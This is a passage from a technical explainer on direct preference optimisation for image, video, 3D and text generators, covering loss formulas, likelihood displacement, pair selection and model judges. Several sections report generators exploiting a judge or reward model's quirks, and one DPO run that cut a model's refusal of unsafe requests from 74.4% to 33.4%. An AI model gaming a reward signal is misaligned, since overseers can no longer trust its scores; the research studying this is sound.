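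The formula doesn't include how much better the winner is, so the judge's easy choice of A over B and its near-arbitrary choice between B and C start with the same weight of 0.5. DPO also changes the probability of whole outputs. If C loses to B because of its fourth apple, the update makes C's correctly spelled sign less likely too. Xiao and colleagues describe the same problem in long chains of reasoning, where one mistake lowers the probability of every correct step around it. If the verdict is wrong, the update pushes the generator in the wrong direction, and the weight stays high for as long as the generator's ranking of the pair differs from the label. Some researchers use noise-corrected losses for this reason.

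A larger β holds the generator closer to the reference model because a smaller change satisfies the loss. With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios gives the same margin as a gap of 5 with β = 0.1. In the language-model experiments that Xiao and colleagues review, lowering β generally helped until it became too small. The model then gave a small set of tokens drastically different probabilities, and its output degraded badly.

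### The version for diffusion and flow models

This loss needs log-probabilities, which a diffusion model can't supply exactly. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains that the exact calculation would require every noisy picture the generator produced on the way to the finished one, and that recovering this sequence is intractable. The standard method, Diffusion-DPO, optimises a bound instead. It adds fresh noise to the finished picture and measures how well the network can identify that noise.

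For each pair, training picks a random noise level t, adds noise ε to the winner and the loser, and has both the generator and the reference model predict the noise in each. Lai and colleagues recommend using the same noise for both pictures, which makes the comparison less variable. The winner's log-ratio then gives way to a difference in squared error:

$$d^w = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w, t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w, t)\|^2$$

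A negative dʷ means that the generator now denoises the winner better than the reference model does. With dˡ defined in the same way for the loser, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(d^w - d^l)\right)$$

β is much larger here than the 0.1 used for text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used β = 500, and Du and colleagues tried values from 100 to 2,000 and also settled on 500. β multiplies a different quantity here, so these values don't hold the generator thousands of times more tightly. A text log-ratio adds up contributions from every token and can easily reach 2 or 3, while a denoising difference comes from one noise level out of perhaps a thousand. The full formula, as *Inversion-DPO* gives it, multiplies β by the number of steps T and by a weight for the noise level, and the common shorter form absorbs both into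 β. Code that averages the squared error over the picture, instead of adding it up, makes the differences smaller still.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.100 on both pictures, and training brings the generator's error to 0.099 on the winner and 0.101 on the loser. Then dʷ − dˡ = −0.002, and β = 500 gives a margin of 0.5, the same as in the text example. With β = 0.1, the margin would be 0.0001. The loss would stay near 0.693, and training would keep updating the generator at almost full weight until the errors had changed enormously.

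A flow model predicts velocity instead of noise. In the usual design, the noisy picture is a mixture (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ of the clean picture x₀ and pure noise x₁, and the velocity is x₁ − x₀. The squared error in noise is therefore (1 − t)² times the squared error in velocity. Substituting this into the loss gives Flow-DPO, which replaces β with β(1 − t)², so the constraint has full strength for a clean picture and weakens to zero as the picture approaches pure noise.

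Liu and colleagues found that this faithful translation worked badly, and that simply keeping β constant worked better. They trained a 1-billion-parameter video model on pairs that their own reward model had labelled, using the average of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. The table shows how often that reward model scored the trained model's video above the starting model's:

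| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, winners only | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

With the varying β, the generator improved its average score by making smoother, better-looking videos that matched their prompts less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting at high noise levels, where the constraint is weak. That explanation seems incomplete, since a small β also shrinks the gradient at those levels, but the difference in results is large. The same reward model chose the winners and measured the win rates, so the table shows how well each version learned the reward model's labels. Human raters also preferred the constant-β model to the starting model.

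### Why the winner can become less likely

In the last row of the worked example, the winner has less than 1% of its original probability, yet the loss is the same as when the winner became 7.4 times more likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser, so it decreases even when both become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster.

This happens often in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and reproduced it with just one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03 during training, on average over ten runs. Most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless. But when they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer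 "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

Razin and colleagues explain that an update moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the winner and the loser. If the two are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated to the winner or even opposite to it. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs consisted of two refusals, so making one less likely also made the other less likely, and the model complied more often.

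How training changes an output's probability also depends on the output's record across all its pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an output's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the chance the current model implies. For example, if output B beats D but loses to A, and the model already implies too high a chance of winning for B, training will make B less likely even though it beats D.

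Diffusion models show the same pattern. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, on human preference pairs and tracked its denoising errors. The gap between the errors on the winning and losing images widened as intended, but both errors rose, and after long training the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts. Du and colleagues saw a worse case in a 14-billion-parameter video model, whose videos were still clear after 600 steps of plain DPO but had broken up into a mosaic-like grid by step 2,000.

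The first result came from training on human labels. Du and colleagues used no labeller, because they took real videos as winners and generated ones as losers. A model judge therefore caused neither result, and better verdicts would not have prevented the collapse.

Du and colleagues offer a rough argument for why errors tend to grow when nothing constrains them. A video prediction is a point in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and almost all of its volume lies far from any given target. If an unconstrained update were like a random draw from a ball of radius R around the target, the chance of landing within distance r of the target would be (r/R)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and r at 99% of R, that is about 1 in 23,000. Gradient updates aren't random draws, so this is more an intuition than a proof. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex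 f-Divergences* (2026) still describes the theory of displacement as partial.

A fall in the winner's probability is not always a bad sign, however. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained text models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers with other chatbots'. Neither raising the winners' probability nor widening the gap between winners and losers reliably improved the answers. Slightly lower winner probabilities tended to go with more varied output and better results on new prompts. Very wide gaps went with worse results, especially after about 1,000 training steps.

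For text, Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most likely next tokens. If their combined probability shrinks, or the spread of probability among them starts to narrow after widening, the model's quality has probably peaked. The nearest equivalent for a diffusion model is the denoising error on winners, which is easy to log separately from the loss.

### Adding a supervised loss

The usual remedy is to add a second term that rewards the generator for making the winner likely in absolute terms. For text, this term is −log π_θ(y_w | x) times a constant, and Shi and colleagues report that both Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron used it. For a diffusion or flow model, Du and colleagues add r times the squared error on the winner. In plain DPO, the pull towards the winner fades along with the gradient weight, but the extra term keeps that pull at r or above.

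The extra term's weight, r, has to be large enough to keep training stable. In tests with β = 500, training was highly unstable at r = 25 and only partly stabilised at r = 50. From r = 125, which is about the size of DPO's own multiplier, training was smooth and the model kept improving. The default sets r equal to that multiplier throughout training. On 495 test clips, human raters judged the regularised model's video quality better than plain DPO's in 262 cases and worse in 129. Against supervised training alone, it was better in 258 cases and worse in 142. The advantage over DPO was smaller on a second, more varied dataset (169 better, 99 worse, 232 the same).

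The term also limits the gain in movement. In text-to-video tests, plain DPO raised an automatic measure of the amount of movement in the videos from 0.34 to 0.50, while the regularised version raised it only to 0.41.

A supervised term helps more when the winners are better. Du and colleagues used real videos as winners, and these were better than anything the generator could make. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, supervised training on the winners alone beat plain Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5. For SDXL, a stronger model, the same training made all five worse than before training. The likely reason is that the winners were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own pictures but not better than SDXL's. In a pipeline with a model judge, the winner is usually the better of two pictures from the generator itself, so the supervised term can steady training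 but probably adds little quality.

Other remedies act on the loser. Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's part of the gradient by a factor

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here gʷ and gˡ are the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the network's output, and μ is a safety setting. When the two gradients point in similar directions, pushing the loser's error up would also push the winner's up, so λ weakens that push. When they don't, λ is 1 and nothing changes. To a first approximation, this stops the winner's error from rising at any step.

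Adding the factor to Diffusion-DPO increased the time per step only from 183 to 184 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new model's pictures scored higher than plain DPO's in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic measures. The gains on SDXL were smaller, and Fu and colleagues report no human ratings.

A developer can also remove the pairs that cause this problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that dropping pairs whose two responses had very similar internal representations worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

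Many video developers also limit which weights can change. Liu et al. and Du et al. trained only small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA, after finding that updating every weight could make the model collapse. Developers must still decide how long to train. Liu et al. warn that excessive training with Flow-DPO badly damaged quality while the targeted scores kept improving.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

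In the original form of DPO, now called offline DPO, the developer samples outputs from the reference model, has them labelled once, and trains on that fixed set. If the pairs come from some other model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the winners, so that the reference model is more likely to produce outputs of that kind.

Training on a fixed set of pairs makes that set less useful, because the generator can shift probability from the outputs in those pairs to outputs that no judge has compared. If the apple generator starts to produce grid artifacts, the old pairs won't include a losing picture with those artifacts.

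Online DPO samples new candidates from the current generator during training, and those candidates would include the artifacts. This probably explains why fresh labels helped in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Making new preference pairs requires generating new outputs, which takes about 70% of the time in online training of language models, according to an estimate cited by Xiao and colleagues. OPTune, one method they review, reduces this time by regenerating only the responses with low rewards.

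Developers who train in rounds, with a new batch of pairs each time, also have to choose a reference model for each round. Some keep the original, and others replace it with the latest generator, which loosens the constraint more than the value of β suggests. When the reference is replaced, each round that reaches its optimum multiplies an output's probability by another factor of e^(r/β). If the rewards stay the same, five such rounds at β = 0.5 produce the same generator as one optimal round at β = 0.1.

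A verdict is about a prompt and two outputs and doesn't depend on the generator's weights. The developer can therefore change β, the learning rate, the reference model or the loss itself and train again on the same verdicts. A new reference model requires new reference probabilities or denoising errors, but no new judging. The developer needs new verdicts when there are new outputs to compare, or when the judging criteria or the judge changes.

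Refreshing preference pairs can require many more judge calls than using a fixed dataset. With 10,000 prompts and four candidates per prompt, comparing every pair in both presentation orders takes 120,000 calls. Refreshing every pair five times adds 600,000.

A reward model can replace some of the calls to the judge. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes training one on human ratings to label new samples from a video generator, then re-tuning it periodically on new human labels as the generator changed. A pipeline with a VLM judge could use the judge's labels instead, querying it only for each re-tuning.

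## Which candidates and pairs carry a signal

Every preference pair requires image generation, judge calls and training time, but many pairs provide no training signal. If two pictures of an apple both match the prompt, a judge without a tie option must still pick one, and its choice may depend on which picture came first. A pair is useful when its outputs differ in a way that matters and the judge can detect the difference. Developers can get more useful pairs by generating more candidates, choosing carefully among them, or deliberately making one output worse.

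### How many candidates to draw

Suppose each apple picture is simply right or wrong, and the generator gets it right with probability s. A set of K independent pictures contains at least one of each kind with probability

$$1 - s^K - (1-s)^K$$

| Chance that one picture is right | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
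| 99% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The formula gives the same value for s and 1 − s, so a prompt the generator almost always gets wrong is as unhelpful as one it almost always gets right. Choosing prompts of medium difficulty can therefore help more than drawing extra candidates.

Quality also varies by degree. If it follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst picture is 1.13 standard deviations with two candidates, 2.33 with five and 3.08 with ten. Going from two candidates to five about doubles the gap, but going from five to ten widens it by only about a third. These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, the expected real gap between its top and bottom picks is half as large.

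### Best against worst, or every pair

With five candidates per prompt, a developer can train on all ten pairs or only on the best and worst pictures, the pair with the widest gap in quality. Using all ten pairs gets more training data from the same pictures. But most of the other pairs contain pictures that are closer in quality, and a picture in the middle of the ranking wins some comparisons and loses others, so the updates involving it partly cancel.

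For the DPO stage described in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, human annotators picked the best and worst of several images generated from different random seeds. They could also mark the whole set as unsatisfactory, which keeps the best image in a bad set from being labelled as preferred.

A developer can also require a minimum score gap within each pair. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) compares noisy pictures partway through generation and keeps the best and worst as a pair only if their scores differ by more than a threshold. Raising the threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) instead sorts pairs by how far apart their pictures rank, then trains on the widest gaps first and moves to narrower ones. It leaves out ambiguous pairs so that the generator is less likely to learn the reward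 model's biases.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) trains on the full list of scored candidates instead of pairs. Each picture's weight depends on its score relative to the rest of the group, so the size of a score gap matters, unlike in ordinary DPO. But this method needs a numerical score for every picture, and VLM judges are usually less accurate at scoring pictures separately than at comparing them.

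### Near-duplicates and pairs with no clear winner

Two pictures can be equally good without looking alike. *OSPO* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls a pair "preference-ambiguous" if both pictures meet exactly the same requirements of the prompt. For example, two very different apple pictures are preference-ambiguous if both misspell OPEN and are otherwise correct. Oh and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 examples by taking the best and worst of several pictures, and found such pairs in every category of prompt.

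Two pictures can also carry a useful signal when they are almost identical, for example if the only difference is that a sign reads OPEN in one and OPNE in the other. A filter that removes pairs with similar pixels would drop this pair, although it isolates the spelling mistake better than most. Such pairs still call for caution, because Razin and colleagues found that very similar text responses can cause DPO to make the preferred response less likely.

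Oh and colleagues change the prompt for the losing picture so that the two pictures in a pair differ clearly. They replace a detail, swap two details or drop one, so the loser might come from a prompt for two apples instead of three. They also add the same background description to both prompts to keep the rest of the scene similar. Their generator, Janus-Pro-7B, can also read images, so it judges its own pictures by answering a yes/no question about each requirement. A picture's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions.

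For each prompt, they make three pairs, discard any pair whose winner scores below 0.6 or whose loser passes every question, and train on the remaining pair with the highest-scoring winner. The table gives scores on the colour, shape and texture prompts of T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that uses a separate model to check the pictures. The untrained generator scored 0.418.

| Pair selection | With added background detail | Without it |
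| --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering or selection | 0.716 | 0.618 |
| Filtering only | 0.725 | 0.549 |
| Selecting the best winner only | 0.724 | 0.627 |
| Both | 0.756 | 0.641 |

Training on unfiltered pairs gave most of the improvement, so how Oh and colleagues made the pairs seems to matter more than how they chose among them. They describe filtering and selection as consistently helpful, but filtering alone lowered the score when the prompts had no added detail. Making several pairs per prompt worked better than making one, and the benefit levelled off as the number grew. SILMM, an earlier method that uses the best and worst pictures from a single prompt, reached about 0.58 with the same generator, though other parts of its training also differed. Oh and colleagues used a method related to DPO that has no reference model, and added a supervised loss on the winners.

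### The SearchGen recipe

Image generators often fail because they lack information about how the requested subject looks, for example the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, July 2026) presents SearchGen, in which a VLM searches the web for pictures and facts and then writes a fuller prompt for the generator. One stage of the project trains the generator with DPO on pictures it made itself.

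The generator draws five candidate pictures per prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B scores each one separately on nine dimensions, including a checklist of required details, the accuracy of any text, and physical plausibility. The highest-scoring picture becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. A penalty discourages pairs of nearly identical pictures. It is based on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Scoring the pictures separately takes five judge calls per prompt, while comparing all ten pairs in both orders would take twenty.

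For Flux.2-Klein-4B, a flow model, training used about 7,000 pairs and β = 100, and took 24 hours on eight GPUs. The reference model was a slowly moving average of the generator instead of a fixed copy, which loosens the constraint as training goes on. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after the DPO stage, with the same search model in both cases:

| Generator | Prompts that need search | Prompts that don't |
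| --- | --- | --- |
| Flux.2-Klein-4B | 26.4 → 29.2 | 54.6 → 54.0 |
| Bagel-7B | 23.4 → 24.7 | 52.6 → 52.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a different model from the training judge, gave these scores. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human ratings on 500 pictures. But both judges follow the same nine-part scoring scheme, so a picture that satisfies the scheme without being better could score well with both.

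Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO moved knowledge from the search results into the generator's weights, but their scores without search suggest that this effect was small. With search turned off, DPO raised Klein's score on the search-intensive prompts from 24.1 to 25.0, and Bagel's from 21.5 to 22.4. Most of Klein's gain with search on probably came from using the search results better. The results cover the DPO stage as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of best-against-worst selection from that of the similarity penalty.

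### A 3D generator trained on furniture

SearchGen's generators had plenty of room to improve on the hard prompts. In *Judging to Improve* (June 2026), Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi tried to train a generator that was already good at its task. They used TRELLIS, an open flow model that turns a single photo into a 3D object, and wanted to improve its furniture without using human labels. They aimed for a 65% win rate against the original model on furniture not seen in training.

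Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled the training pairs, and InternVL3-8B measured the results. Because the two judges came from different families, TRELLIS couldn't succeed just by learning the training judge's quirks. Both judges compared each pair in both orders, and Asaria and colleagues discarded any verdict that changed with the order.

When Qwen2.5-VL judged from seven images at once, including the source photo and several views of the objects, its verdict flipped on every pair. Showing it only two images, one per candidate, fixed this.

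The next problem was the rendering. Asaria and colleagues had drawn each object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, known as Gaussian splats, which hid holes and missing parts. When one object in a pair was obviously broken, the judge picked it about as often as the intact one. The researchers switched to normal maps, which colour each part of a surface by the direction it faces, and combined four views of an object into one image. The judge could then tell the broken objects from the intact ones.

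They also found that a judge without the source photo can reward a clean but wrong object, such as a tidy stool made from a photo of a chair. The two-image format contributes to this problem because it leaves out the photo. They responded by showing more views and checking that the judge could recognise large differences in quality. Neither step gives the judge information about what was in the photo, so the problem remains in a milder form.

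#### Making pairs the judge could tell apart

Asaria and colleagues began with independent samples, objects that TRELLIS made from the same photo with different random starts. The judge flipped on 15 of 16 pairs, leaving one usable verdict.

They describe a flip rate near 1 as random, but a judge choosing at random would flip on only about half of all pairs, and on at least 15 of 16 only about once in 3,900 attempts. A rate of 94% means that the judge was choosing by position. It evidently detected no difference large enough to override its position bias, but the samples may still have differed in quality. A judge with less bias might have found usable pairs among them, and no person checked for any.

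In their companion study, *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), the flip rate was only about 26%, on pairs that came from two different generators and included deliberately damaged objects. Asaria and colleagues conclude that the flip rate falls as the true gap in quality grows. This is plausible, since the companion study's two judges agreed on 95–97% of the pairs with the most visible differences and on 72% of a more ambiguous group. But the two studies also used different objects and renderings, and smaller samples in the companion study had flip rates of around 40%.

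To create a larger gap, they paired an object made with the full 25 sampling steps with one made in 2 steps and without guidance. Guidance makes the output follow the photo more closely. The judge preferred the 25-step object 89% of the time. The developer already knows which object should win in these pairs, so the verdict mainly confirms that the difference is visible.

#### Six methods and their results

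Asaria and colleagues list six methods, two of which are DPO with β = 0.1 and with β = 0.5. They also tried ORPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, and supervised training on the judge's favourite objects. For a fifth method, they cropped, partly covered, shrank and blurred photos, then trained TRELLIS to produce the objects it would have made from the clean photos. All five changed the flow model through small add-on matrices (LoRA).

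The sixth method did not change the flow model. TRELLIS works from features that another vision model, DINOv2, extracts from the photo. Asaria and colleagues trained a small adapter to turn the features of a damaged photo into those of the clean version. This is ordinary supervised learning and uses no preference verdicts.

| Method | Photos | Win rate against the original | Change in geometry score |
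| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, judge's favourites | Clean | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Clean | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | Clean | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| ORPO | Clean | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Supervised, clean-photo objects | Severe damage | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Severe damage | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Feature repair | Mild damage | 0.125 | +0.06 |
| Feature repair | Medium damage | 0.25 | 0.00 |
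| Feature repair | Severe damage | 0.50 | +0.06 |

No method reached the target, and Asaria and colleagues describe the best result as parity with the original model. They argue that on clean photos TRELLIS was already as good as the judge could recognise, partly because its training data included similar furniture. On damaged photos, they say, there was room to improve, but small changes to the flow model disappeared over the many sampling steps and left the finished object almost the same. They think feature repair worked better because the damaged features were the bottleneck, though it couldn't recover information that the damage had destroyed.

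The explanation for clean photos fits the high flip rate. The one about sampling steps is less convincing as a general account, because Wang and colleagues also trained small add-on matrices on a flow model, and that model's scores improved.

The choice of β may have contributed. Values of 0.1 and 0.5 are normal for text, but Wang and colleagues used 100 for their flow model, and the video studies described earlier used 500. In the diffusion loss, the margin is β/2 times the gap between the winner's and loser's changes in error. If that error is an average here too, β = 0.5 gives a margin of 0.5 only when the gap reaches 2, and the model's error before training was only about 0.09. Such a loss does little to stop the error from growing, and in the β = 0.5 run it rose to 4.9. Asaria and colleagues call β = 0.5 too aggressive. However, a small β doesn't explain why the β = 0.1 runs left the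 geometry unchanged.

#### How to read the win rates

The test set had only eight objects, so a win rate of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.84, which covers both a clear loss and a result well above the target. The apparent trend in feature repair is a rise from one win to two and then four. A difference as large as the one between mild and severe damage would occur by chance about 28% of the time. Asaria and colleagues call the win rates directional.

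The zeros depend on how the count treats discarded verdicts. If a trained model makes almost the same objects as the original, the judge should flip on most pairs. Excluding those pairs would leave few or no verdicts for calculating a rate, while counting them as non-wins would give 0.00 even if the trained model never lost a comparison.

The published figures suggest that the study used both methods. Asaria and colleagues attribute the zeros on clean photos to flipped verdicts, so those flips apparently counted as non-wins. The rate of 0.125 is one win in eight, which also suggests that every object stayed in the count. But they report a rate of about 0.5 "where estimable" for the original model compared with itself, which makes sense only if flips were left out.

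The DPO result of 0.00 therefore probably means that DPO won none of its eight comparisons in both orders, not that it lost all eight. The best result, from feature repair, is uncertain for the same reason. If flips counted as non-wins, feature repair won four comparisons in both orders, and some of the other four may have been flips, in which case it won more often than it lost.

The check on the evaluation judge also has a gap. Asaria and colleagues report that InternVL3 preferred objects from clean photos to objects from damaged ones in 83–100% of cases, but their results by severity include a rate of only 50% for medium damage, where the judge apparently couldn't distinguish the two. The study is good evidence that independent samples from a strong generator can leave a small judge with almost nothing to label, but much weaker evidence that DPO can't improve such a generator.

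### Text-only evidence on built-in quality gaps

The 25-step and 2-step pairs assume that a gap in quality is enough for a generator to learn from, even if the winner is no better than what it already produces. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models. All the evidence in this part comes from text and may not carry over to images or 3D objects.

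One experiment started with a model whose answers averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings. Supervised training on answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three sections and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three sections, DPO hardly changed the average (6.1). DPO thus trained the model to follow the direction of the difference between the paired answers, far beyond the three sections in the preferred ones.

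The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. In a larger test, they paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always labelled the larger model's answer the winner. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to score answers from much stronger models. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

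In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues found that this shortcut often fails (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*). Training OLMo2-1B on pairs of answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge, raised its average benchmark score by 4.80 points. They then rewrote the answers using one larger and one smaller model, always treating the larger model's answer as the winner. Across five such model pairs, the average change was −0.14 points.

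Their explanation is that the generator can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer. Suppose a share p_c of the larger model's answers have some feature, such as bold text, and a share p_r of the smaller model's answers do. A classifier that looks only at this feature then picks the labelled winner with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90% of the larger model's answers use bold text and 30% of the smaller model's do, bold text alone predicts the winner 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because bold text still predicts the winner in the new pairs.

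Curci and colleagues found such features in their data. For one pair of models, the winner was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judge-ranked data. On maths answers from two other pairs, a classifier that saw only formatting separated winners from losers with AUROC scores of 83% and 100%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. During training, models learned to rank the single-pair data about 27 percentage points more accurately than the judge-ranked data, yet they improved less on benchmarks.

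Using nine models to write the answers, still without a judge, gave better results than the average single pair for three of the four trained models. Gemma2-2B gained 0.82 points with the average single pair, 2.00 with the nine models, and 3.83 with judge-ranked data. The judge-ranked answers also came from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. Curci and colleagues also didn't retrain with the formatting cues removed, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

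The furniture pairs have the same structure as the single-pair text data, because every winner came from 25 sampling steps and every loser from 2. Any visible trace of the 2-step sampling identifies the loser, just as the amount of motion might in video pairs. TRELLIS presumably leaves few such traces when it runs all 25 steps, so learning to avoid them might not improve its normal output. The altered prompts in OSPO are less prone to this problem, since the loser might have the wrong number of apples in one pair and the wrong colour in the next.

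Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, approach selection from the other side and choose pairs before anyone has judged them. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one. Under their assumptions, both bounds are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here n is the number of labelled pairs, and I measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to each change in its parameters. Σ_D measures how much information the chosen pairs give about those changes, and the dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse. A pair of near-duplicate outputs adds almost nothing to Σ_D, because a parameter change affects both in nearly the same way. The best set of pairs covers the parameter changes that most affect the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues estimate both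 matrices from the reference model.

They tested this by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. For each of 175 prompts, they generated eight responses and labelled one pair. Training on pairs chosen with their criterion gave a better balance between positive sentiment and staying close to the reference model than training on arbitrary pairs. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, and the model trained on their selection won more often than one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

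Han and colleagues assume that labeling takes much more resources than generating outputs, so it makes sense to generate many outputs and label few pairs. That is reasonable for human labels but less so when a model judges images. In one round of OSPO on eight GPUs, generating the images took 6.8 hours, judging them took 6.5, and preference training took 1.8. Generating many extra images to save a few judge calls would gain little there.

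## Results for image compression, image generation and video

The furniture generator never measurably beat the original model, but training on a model judge's labels had already improved a much weaker generator in 2024. Wu, Huang and Wei fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on labels from GPT-4 Vision and, separately, on three human-labelled datasets. People then compared each fine-tuned model's pictures with the original model's.

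### GPT-4 Vision against human labels

VisionPrefer, the GPT-4 Vision dataset, contains 1.2 million preference choices. Its prompts come from Stable Diffusion users, who often repeat the same style words (28.5% of the prompts mention "artstation", an art website), so GPT-4 rewrote them in plainer language. Four generators supplied the pictures. GPT-4 Vision rated each picture from 1 to 5 on prompt-following, aesthetics, freedom from distortion, and harmlessness. In each pair, the picture with the higher average rating won.

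The judge scored pictures separately instead of comparing them. Wu, Huang and Wei had tried both formats on 1,500 human-labelled examples, and GPT-4 Vision agreed with people more often when it scored pictures separately. In the GenArena tests, newer models agreed with people more often when they compared pictures. In the earlier 2024 test, the judge could declare a tie when it compared two pictures, which may have lowered its accuracy.

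They trained on the pairs with D3PO, another adaptation of DPO to diffusion models. The table shows how often people preferred the trained model to the original on three sets of prompts:

| Training data | Labels from | DiffusionDB | ReFL | HPD v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageRewardDB | People | 54.3% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| HPD | People | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | People | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
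| VisionPrefer | GPT-4 Vision | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |

Over the three sets, the VisionPrefer model won 736 comparisons and the Pick-a-Pic model 730, each out of roughly 1,240, so the two are indistinguishable. VisionPrefer leads the other two human datasets by 3 to 5 percentage points.

This is a good result for the judge, but the four datasets also differ in their prompts, pictures and size. VisionPrefer is the largest, and about three quarters of its pictures came from models other than Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the stronger SDXL. Some of the gain could come from the higher quality of the preferred pictures. Applying both kinds of label to the same pictures would have been a cleaner test.

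The human study also followed the procedure from the researchers' reinforcement learning experiments, in which each generator generated 64 images per prompt, a reward model picked the best three, and annotators ranked those. The win rates probably reflect this filtering as well as the training.

The harmlessness ratings had a much clearer effect, although the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with a reward model, not DPO. An automatic detector flagged 4.4% of the trained generator's pictures on unsafe prompts, compared with 20.2% when Wu, Huang and Wei left the harmlessness ratings out of the reward model's training data.

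### Later text-to-image work

*MJ-Bench* (2024) tested judges by fine-tuning image generators on each judge's feedback and having people evaluate the results. Small scoring models gave better feedback than open VLMs on image quality and how well images matched their prompts, but the VLMs were more accurate about safety and bias.

People judged the results in both of those studies, but many other studies rely on automatic scores. *AGFSync* generated eight images per prompt and paired the best with the worst. It ranked them with a score that gave a weight of 0.35 to a VLM's answers to questions about the image, 0.55 to CLIP and 0.10 to an aesthetic model. The evaluation again used CLIP and aesthetic scores, along with other metrics, and used GPT-4V's preferences in place of human ones. A generator trained on pairs chosen partly by CLIP should score higher on CLIP if the training works at all,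 so that gain is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization* (RPO), used VLMs to suggest edits to pictures rather than to choose between them. One VLM writes a critique of a picture, another turns the critique into short editing instructions, and an image model called ControlNet redraws the picture. If the prompt asks for three apples and the picture has only two, for example, the instruction might be to add a third. A reward model then picks the original or the edited version as the preferred image. About 60% of the edits were improvements according to ImageReward, and the failed edits could still serve as the rejected image in a pair.

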